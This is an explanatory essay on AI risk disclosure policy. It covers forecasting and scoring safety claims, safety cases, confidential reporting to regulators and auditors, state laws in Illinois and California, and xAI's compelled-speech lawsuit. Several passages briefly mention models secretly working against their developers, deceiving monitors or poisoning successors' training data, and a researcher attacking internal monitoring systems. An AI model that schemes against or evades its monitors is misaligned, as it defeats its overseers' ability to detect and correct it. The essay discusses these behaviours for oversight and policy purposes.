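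The method can also help explain why experts disagree. In one study, a group of experts concerned about AI put the risk of extinction at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.05%, if the first thought they knew almost nothing and the second had strong evidence that it wouldn't happen. But he concedes that his measures are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. The results also depend on how analysts combine experts' answers. If two experts put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and both claim no ignorance, their combined Plausibility is 4% under one standard rule and 32% under another.

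### Twenty quiet releases

Even if every developer gave a probability, checking it would be a problem. Suppose a company says that each of its releases has a 1% chance of causing a serious disaster, but the true figure is 5%. Then 95% of releases would cause no such disaster, compared with 99% if the company were right. Each release without a disaster is therefore slightly better evidence for the false figure than for the true one, by a ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. Over several independent releases without a disaster, these ratios multiply.

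| Quiet releases in a row | Odds favouring the false 1% over the true 5% | Chance of such a run if the truth is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 2.3 to 1 | 36% |
| 40 | 5.2 to 1 | 13% |
| 73 | 20 to 1 | 2% |

More than a third of the time, a company with a 5% risk of disaster per release would get through 20 releases without one. Someone who had started out undecided between 1% and 5% would then be about 70% sure, wrongly, that the risk was 1%. A regulator that wanted odds of 20 to 1 before accepting the 1% claim would have to wait for about 73 releases without a disaster. At four releases a year that takes 18 years, by which time the regulator could learn little about the latest models from the early ones.

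Exactly one disaster in the 20 releases wouldn't settle the matter either. It would favour the true 5%, again by about 2.3 to 1, and the company could still say it had been unlucky. Smaller risks are even harder to check. Telling a claimed risk of one in 10,000 from a risk of one in 2,000, at odds of 20 to 1, would take about 7,500 releases without a disaster.

The Brier score doesn't solve this problem. After a release that causes no disaster, a company that said the risk was 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001, while one that honestly said 5% receives 0.0025. The honest company does better on average, because understating the risk brings a larger penalty when a disaster happens. But if none of the 20 releases causes a disaster, the company that understated the risk gets the better score.

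Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with overestimates. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Using the Brier score, you would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score. The number is so large partly because most of the events aren't rare and the forecasters answer different questions. A rough calculation suggests that about a thousand would be enough if both forecast the same events, all with a true probability below 1%. A regulator could conceivably collect that many forecasts of small incidents, but no one could collect that many forecasts of catastrophes.

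A regulator that scores safety claims should therefore score only those about events that happen fairly often. It shouldn't treat the absence of a catastrophe as proof that a company's estimate of the risk was right, or rank companies by their scores on such estimates. It can judge these estimates only by the evidence and reasoning behind them.

### Reporting below the line

Penalizing developers for reporting a high probability of harm makes their reports less reliable. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, make honest reporting the best strategy only for forecasters who care solely about their score. Suppose a regulator blocks any release with more than a 2% chance of serious harm. A company's safety team thinks the chance is 5%, and a delay would cost $300 million. Reporting 1.9% would avoid the delay and worsen the company's expected Brier score by only about 0.001.

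The company may not even have to lie. In the earlier example, five members of a safety team gave estimates of 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 20%, with a median of 5%. If the limit were 4.5%, leaving out the two most worried members would lower the median to 4%. The company could also narrow the definition of harm, or ask the team to think again until the figure came down. Prosecutors could act on a memo that contradicted the published estimate, but they would have a much harder time if the company had chosen optimists who sincerely believed their low number.

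This also hurts honest companies. A developer that reports 5% has to wait, while a rival with an equally risky model reports 1.9% and takes its customers.

Other forecasters may lean toward high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks, and that in some circles a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. They add that under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to guess high. A developer selling a product has a much more immediate reason to guess low.

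### Forecasts that come due

Supporters of probabilities can accept most of this and still ask for forecasts of test scores, incident counts and release dates, which can be checked later. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think such forecasts are useful for policy. But it is hard to find questions that are both clear and important. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast only because of that definition, which they thought was too weak to mean much for policy.

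Near-term forecasts can also test parts of an estimate that nobody can test as a whole. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that someone will get round its biological safeguards, a 5% chance that such a person wants to build a weapon, and a 20% chance that they would succeed. These multiply to 0.1%. If an outside tester gets round the safeguards in the first week, the 10% becomes roughly 100%, and the overall estimate should rise to about 1%. The other two figures are still guesses, but the developer has had to correct the one that could be checked. The example of the election forecaster and the aliens applies less here, because the forecast is about a step on the way to the harm.

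A forecast can be useful even when it is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts expected a score of 14% on a coding benchmark where a model scored 33%. If they had predicted only "modest progress", they could have claimed to be right, and nobody would have learned that they had underestimated the model's score by more than half. But the error is also a reason for caution, because people who misjudge a test score this badly may be even less accurate about the probability of a catastrophe, where they have no results to correct their estimates.

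Supporters also argue that a range with reasons is better than silence. If a developer says the risk is between 0.1% and 10% and explains what would raise or lower it, an official can at least see that the company doesn't know whether an expensive safeguard is worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor would like forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They are less sure that the number adds anything, since people read the same figure differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. This bewildered experts, who considered 15% very high.

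### Thresholds and safety cases

Capability thresholds in safety frameworks let a company act without estimating how likely a disaster is, because it has chosen its response in advance. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model rated Critical, it also promises safeguards during development. OpenAI has since been rewriting its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

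Thresholds reduce strategic reporting because a test result is harder to slant than an opinion, at least when an outsider runs the test. But somebody still has to decide what counts as "sufficiently". Suppose people make 1,000 requests a year for help with a biological weapon, and a filter stops 99% of them, so ten get through. Whether that is good enough depends on how likely one of those ten people is to succeed, which is the kind of probability the threshold was meant to replace.

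Safety cases, which the nuclear industry already uses, give reviewers more to examine than a bare figure such as 1%. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can challenge a weak step.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an ideal to work towards and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines include training models not to cheat, containing them, and monitoring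 them, with an automatic pause if a serious alert goes unanswered. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

The review process may be the most useful part of the proposal. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) explains that someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought all this would be far better than current practice, but wrote, "I don't know that it would be enough."

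By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company explains that at each stage it asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It also arranged for outsiders to do related checks. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

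- training did not give models an incentive to do so;
- demanding tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

None of these claims contains a percentage, but the third has the same problem as the quiet releases. Suppose OpenAI finds no attempts in 10,000 sessions. If models made an attempt in three of every 10,000 sessions on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. If the monitors caught only half the attempts, the chance would be the same at a rate of six in 10,000. Reviewers can't decide whether the evidence is good enough without knowing what rate they could tolerate.

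Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, and they expect restrictions on AI development to make extinction more likely, which is itself a judgement about likelihood. A reader commenting below their essay asked how they could be so confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

So safety cases and thresholds still rely on probability, but leave it unstated in words such as "enough", "sufficient" and "acceptably". Aviation engineers also argue that an aircraft is safe enough, but they have a numerical target to meet. Without a figure, two of OpenAI's reviewers could approve the same training run, one believing that the chance of serious harm was one in 1,000 and the other one in 20, and not know that they disagreed. The company could ask each reviewer, and whoever wrote the dissenting report, to write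 down a probability and the reasons for it before the decision. If no release depended on staying below a fixed number, they would have less reason to distort their answers.

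## The case for reporting to regulators and auditors

Some people think developers should give a full account of what they know to regulators and auditors, who can inspect their records, instead of publishing it. They argue that hardly anyone can check what a company publishes about its models, and that the details needed to check it are often too dangerous or too valuable to publish. The public would rely mainly on what the regulators and auditors find.

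### Evidence that people can assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general argument in *A Question of Trust*, her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002. British institutions had become more open, yet people seemed to trust them less. O'Neill thought people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, rather than simply become more trusting, which requires evidence they can assess. Publication ends secrecy but does much less to stop deception, and a lot of unsorted information can leave readers more confused. People who know that everything they write will become public may also write blander and less truthful reports. O'Neill wanted institutions to account for their work to people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it.

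Her argument applies well to system cards. Someone who reads that a model solved 11 of 40 hacking tasks can't see the transcripts or run the test again, but an auditor with access to the company's records can. If the company has marked 5% of its test runs wrongly, an auditor who re-marks 60 randomly chosen runs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, while someone who sees only the published score has almost no chance.

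Some of the most useful checks also depend on information that nobody should publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. He found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing enough information for anyone to do this would also have helped attackers. Government testers in Britain and the United States similarly tested unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and the companies used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen their safeguards.

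The argument is weaker where customers can check a claim themselves. For example, a firm that uses a system for bookkeeping can compare the developer's stated error rate with its own results. O'Neill's reasoning also doesn't justify a company withholding harmless information, since academics and journalists can assess evidence too.

### Who would receive what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out which information should go to whom. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so their scheme may also indicate what a developer would accept. It works as follows:

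1. The developer sorts its information into three groups. The first, on development and deployment, includes the design, data and computing power of current and upcoming training runs. The second, on risks and harms, covers test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. The third, on mitigations, describes safeguards and company procedures, including occasions when those procedures failed.
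2. The government receives all three. Officials can use them to ask for further tests, write standards or decide what to regulate.
3. Other developers receive the second and third groups, but only if they contribute reports of their own. They can use what they learn to revise their danger thresholds, plan for emergencies or screen customers.
4. Independent experts from universities and civil society receive much the same information as the developers. They advise both the companies and the government, including on what the reports should cover.

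Kolt and colleagues say that government bodies that receive reports must be able to keep secrets, understand the reports and act on them impartially. In 2024 they suggested several American bodies, including the AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the National Security Council and the Federal Trade Commission. For Britain they suggested the UK AI Safety Institute. A cybersecurity agency might receive reports on hacking, and a biosecurity agency reports on pathogens.

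In biology, for example, only the government would get a list of the papers and datasets used in training. The government, rival developers and outside experts would all learn whether the model could tell someone how to obtain or make a pandemic pathogen, and whether the developer had left dangerous papers out of the training data. This arrangement protects commercial secrets better than it protects the public from misuse, because the most dangerous findings go to the most recipients. Kolt and colleagues list leaks and misuse by recipients among the risks, and would require officials and experts to have strong information security.

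Companies have reasons to stay out of such a scheme. A report might help competitors, embarrass the company or give an injured customer evidence for a lawsuit. A duty to hand over test results may also lead some developers to test less. Kolt and colleagues suggest several remedies. Incident reports shared with other developers would describe the hazard but not the model's design. They could also omit the company's name, although readers might guess it from the tests. Developers that join voluntarily could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, legislators could penalise careless or deliberate misreporting and create safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from their participation.

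A narrow safe harbour makes reporting safer for developers without removing their reason to warn people. In the earlier example of the coding agent that occasionally deletes customers' files, it would stop a customer who lost files from using the developer's report to the regulator as evidence, but the customer could still sue over the loss. A broad safe harbour might block the lawsuit itself, and then the developer could tell the regulator, say nothing to its customers and avoid paying for the damage.

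California and Illinois have adopted only part of this approach. Both collect confidential reports, but neither state's law provides for sharing them with other developers or outside experts. If one company's model learns to deceive its monitors, its rivals may not hear of it from the state until the state publishes an anonymized annual summary, if at all.

### Models used inside the company

Outsiders can't test a model that only its developer's staff can use. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models that do privileged work inside a company, such as research, writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. They count these models even if the public can use them too. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research or poison the training data of its successors. They propose four categories of disclosure, each with a benefit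 and a risk:

| Category | What developers would report | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, benchmark scores, and the share of computing power internal models use | Outsiders can see how fast AI is advancing inside the company | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work unsupervised, and how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident could do | Rivals learn the company's methods, and weak oversight attracts criticism |
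| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, other safeguards, and the results of stress tests | Experts can look for weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether the company has prepared for known dangers | Companies may avoid examining their own procedures closely |

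Their answer to most of these risks is to publish a summary and give the details in confidence to regulators or independent evaluators. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues think four disclosures would bring the most benefit for the least trouble:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
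- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these requires a number. An official would learn far more from "Experts reviewed 30% of the changes" than from "our processes include human oversight", and an auditor could check the figure against the company's logs.

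Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such reports are hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could expose them later. That seems optimistic, since a record exposes a lie only if someone discovers the truth, and delaying a model can cost a company far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Giving outside evaluators access to the models is a better safeguard. METR has carried out what Charnock and colleagues describe as the first assessment of these risks across several companies, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google let it use the strongest models they had in-house.

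In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI internally to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the National Law Review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to begin hiring auditors in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The company must provide all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may restrict copying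 and note-taking or require the auditor to read the documents on its premises.

Reporting to regulators and auditors could make the ban on misleading statements much easier to enforce. In an earlier example, a developer announced that its model posed no biological risk, although its safety team had estimated the risk at 15%. The public would probably never learn of that estimate, but an auditor who asked how the company reached its conclusion might find it quickly.

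The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the act, officials receive the redacted version, although the National Law Review says that the state receives the full report. Officials would therefore see little more than the public does, unless the company gave them more or they obtained it another way.

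Industry groups objected that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private companies would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety, according to the Daily Herald. The objection is partly right. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, but whether it "substantially complied" is open to argument, especially if the framework is vague.

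California has begun to set standards for auditors, although it doesn't require developers to hire them. An act that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations must have technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and report each year on their methods and funding. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework". If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed an identified standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case. This gives careful companies a modest reason to pay for an audit, but doesn't give them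 the immunity of a broad safe harbour.

The companion act, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the act covers, and anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct. Auditors must avoid interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions would also have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards. The official summary of the final act doesn't include that waiting period, so an auditor may be able to join a company soon after giving it a favourable report.

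A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require independent audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 to replace differing state rules with a national standard.

### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit may come long after a company has trained, used and released a model. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a faster check in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's examination of four claims about OpenAI's models, described in the previous section, is an early result.

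Embedded evaluators could ask for another test before a decision instead of criticising its absence months later. They could also see results that the company didn't select for publication. But companies have only promised this access voluntarily. Unless the agreements say otherwise, a company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement when they become inconvenient. A regulator should at least know what access the evaluators have and whether they are free to report a disagreement. Bommasani and colleagues wanted similar information about any outside tester to be public.

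### Employees who report concerns

Employees may know what a company left out of the records that auditors see. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (California Governor's Office, 2025). But its special protections cover only staff responsible for critical safety risks, so an engineer on a product team who finds a falsified test result probably isn't covered.

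*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Employees who are not eligible have to rely on California's general employment law, which protects reports of lawbreaking more clearly than reports of a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so an employee could easily discover such a danger. Illinois limits its special protections to the same group of employees as SB 53, although others can report violations under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

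The protection's narrow scope matters most when companies report in confidence. Researchers can sometimes catch a false public claim by testing the model, but nobody outside the company and the agency sees a false confidential summary. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to limit who is covered, because the protected reports go only to the authorities and to people inside the company. Legislators could extend the protection to all staff and contractors with little extra risk to those secrets.

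### Disclosure without minimum standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes SB 53 more strongly, arguing that even accurate disclosure leaves the public unprotected. A company could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and an honest auditor would have to report that the company had followed it. If a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, SB 53 requires it to reduce that risk only as far as it promised to in its own framework.

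The group argues that a federal law would need four things that SB 53 lacks:

- a systematic way to verify compliance;
- minimum standards for companies' safety measures;
- an agency with the power to update the rules;
- emergency powers to deal with an imminent catastrophe.

Illinois's audits address only the first. For the second, the group pointed to New York's RAISE Act. The version legislators first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the 2026 amendments removed those requirements. The European Union comes closer to what the group wants, because its AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model.

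The difficulty of setting minimum standards is mainly a reason to let an agency revise them, which is the group's third request. Tests are crude and experts disagree about the risks, so a legislature that picked a standard today might require safeguards that don't work. The point about emergencies still stands, because a state official who reads in a confidential report that a model has begun to deceive its developer can do little under SB 53 except pass the report on, or refer the company to the Attorney General if it has broken the act.

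### Expertise, payment and secrecy

Regulators often lack the expertise to understand what they receive. California sends its confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois to its emergency management agency, whose usual work includes responding to fires and floods. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments will need considerable time and talent to build the necessary expertise. This also costs money. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency responsible for an earlier version of the auditor register expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on it.

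Governments can develop expertise, as the British and American testers who broke through the companies' classifiers have shown. The difficulty is getting the reports to people like them. Illinois allows officials to send incident reports to the federal government, but the act doesn't expressly allow them to send summaries of risks from internal use. A state that can't hire its own specialists should at least be able to send those summaries to people who can interpret them.

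Auditors have a financial reason to be lenient with the developers who pay them. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on an auditor's conclusions, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. If an audit earns a firm $2 million a year and the firm hopes to keep the client for ten years, a harsh first report could cost it $18 million in later fees. Illinois also bars financial interests between the two companies, but its audit rules neither require a developer to change auditors nor let the state appoint one.

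Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested how the way auditors are hired and paid affects pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, and published the results in 2013. Auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. A model's tendency to deceive is harder to measure than smoke, so AI auditors would have more room to interpret results in a client's favor. Illinois could copy the Gujarat design by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors from a list.

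Secrecy also excludes critics whom neither the company nor the state chose. An independent analyst could dispute OpenAI's biological tests of o1-preview only because the company had published them. If it had sent them only to an agency, in confidence, the agency might have missed the flaw, and nobody else could have pointed it out. Confidential reporting makes the regulator hard to judge as well, because voters who never hear about a warning can't tell whether officials ignored it.

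Publishing an audit's methods and conclusions while keeping dangerous details confidential would reduce this problem. Illinois comes close to this by requiring developers to publish the redacted audit report and describe what they removed. California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use have no public version, so people living near a company's laboratory can't find out whether the company has warned the state about the models inside.

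## The case against compulsory disclosure

Someone can believe that developers ought to be candid and still oppose a law requiring it, because compulsion has drawbacks that a moral duty doesn't. It may destroy the value of trade secrets, force companies to state opinions they would rather keep private, show attackers where a system is weak, or make staff afraid to say what they think. Elon Musk's company xAI has raised the first two objections in a lawsuit that could affect most American laws on AI disclosure.

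### Trade secrets

One of the more valuable things a developer knows is which data improve a model. Suppose a company spends $40 million testing 200 sources of chemistry data and finds 12 that help. If a law requires it to name them, a rival can license the same 12 without paying for the search. Next time, the company may wait for someone else to search. Publication also can't be undone, because rivals will still know the names if a court later strikes down the law.

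xAI made this argument on December 29, 2025, when it sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, the state's law on training-data summaries. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the act as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI claimed that California was violating the US Constitution in three ways:

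- by compelling the company to speak, contrary to the First Amendment;
- by taking its property, in the form of trade secrets, without compensation, contrary to the Fifth;
- by enforcing an act too vague for a company to know how to comply, contrary to the Fourteenth.

The company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the act against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on March 4, 2026.

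On the property claim, Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too general. According to Mondaq, xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which supports California in the case, says xAI has complied too, with no apparent harm to its business.

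These facts weaken xAI's case more than they weaken the general argument. AB 2013 asks for so little detail that developers can probably comply without revealing their secrets. If courts read the act as requiring developers to name all 12 chemistry sources, the summary would be more useful to both readers and rivals, and a company could describe its loss to a judge much more concretely.

The property claim is also stronger for older systems. AB 2013 covers systems released more than two years before it became law, so some developers invested in their data when they had no reason to expect they would have to describe it. Legislators could avoid this by covering only future systems, but the law would then not require disclosure for many models already in use.

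Bernal was not persuaded by the vagueness claim either. xAI had argued that "high-level summary", "dataset" and "data point" were unclear. He replied that a precise list of topics follows "high-level summary", and that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He left open for later whether the act means different things by "training" data and "development" data.

Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold failure modes than to withhold training data. A rival gains little from learning that another company's coding agent deletes files in three jobs out of a thousand. The developer may lose sales if customers find out, but only because the product is worse than they had thought. Trade secrecy is therefore mainly an argument against detailed public disclosure of training data, and confidential reporting to a regulator would address much of that concern.

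### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A state that can demand answers from companies can influence a public debate by choosing the questions. Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, gave the example of a law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would find this useful when choosing a platform, but few supporters of disclosure would want such a law, so usefulness to customers can't be enough to justify compulsion.

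American courts use three tests for laws that compel speech, and the choice of test often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them roughly as follows:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say, outside commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
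| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

Suppose a law required drinks companies to print the amount of sugar on each bottle. Under *Zauderer*, the state would have to show little more than that the label could reasonably be expected to help shoppers. Under *Central Hudson*, it would have to show that the label directly helps them, and the companies could argue that a less demanding rule would work as well. Under strict scrutiny, the state would need a compelling reason and would have to use any less restrictive method that served the same purpose, so a court might well strike down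 the law if the state could publish the sugar figures itself.

The two easier tests are named after Supreme Court cases about advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), New York had stopped an electricity company from promoting electricity use. In *Zauderer* (1985), Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" to say that losing clients might still owe court costs.

#### Why the judge chose the harder test

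Bernal first found that a training-data summary probably counts as commercial speech. It doesn't propose a sale, as commercial speech usually does, but it gives customers information they can use to compare models. His example was a person who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on particular medical data. xAI argued that California was really trying to influence its models' viewpoints by exposing the data to accusations of bias. Bernal found nothing in the act to support this, and noted that the language about bias came from a labour group that had backed the bill.

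The judge then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside rules against misleading advertisements, and AB 2013 is not such a rule. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, which is harder for the state to satisfy.

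Under that test, Bernal found it hard to believe that no customer could use the summaries. But he had little evidence, and thought a trial might show that the summaries do not help much or that California had asked for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", though not a likelihood. A company with a 40% chance of winning would lose a motion like this one but could still win the case.

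A very general summary exposes few secrets, so xAI has trouble showing that California has taken its property. But the more general the summary, the harder it is for California to answer the speech claim by showing that the summary helps customers.

#### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that Bernal's ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. California and its supporters replied in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summary to the list of ingredients on a food packet. The brief's lawyers point out that xAI had itself compared training data to ingredients when it was arguing about trade secrets.

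They also reject xAI's argument that its summary can't be commercial speech because the company has no economic reason to publish it. A tobacco seller has no economic reason to publish health warnings either, and disclosure laws exist largely to make sellers publish information they would rather withhold.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also sided with the state. In *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, it argues that governments need room to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. A group of AI researchers told the court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One of their reasons was benchmark contamination. If a test's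 questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case its score will overstate what it can do.

A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and AB 2013 remains in force.

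Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten other laws less. Even if California wins, a ruling that applies the *Central Hudson* test would give companies better grounds to challenge the next disclosure law.

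### Facts and opinions

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* shows what kind of disclosure law is likely to fail. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech and misinformation, and what they did about each. X, formerly Twitter, sued. When the state called the law a transparency measure, Judge Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He wrote that a company's existing content policies may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are not. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could pass that test.

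Listing its datasets doesn't require xAI to say what counts as misinformation. But an estimate of the chance of catastrophe looks much more like an opinion, and a decision on November 9, 2026 made such estimates harder to require.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit considered three kinds of climate disclosure by large companies. By two votes to one, it let California require them to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the companies themselves. It found that two other requirements were probably unconstitutional:

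- reporting the emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties, which the court thought too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech;
- reporting climate-related financial risks, which National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* describes as calling for predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements.

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's objection that the law on financial risk required companies to answer a "speculative and contested policy question". The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel may review it. The dissenting judge would have blocked even California's requirement that companies report their own emissions, so a rehearing could also block that requirement.

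When a developer reports that its model solved 11 of 40 hacking tasks, or how often the model deleted files, it is like a company reporting its own emissions, because it measured its own product. An estimate that the model has a 15% chance of substantially helping a novice make a pathogen is a prediction and depends on what strangers will do with the model, the two features that troubled the court.

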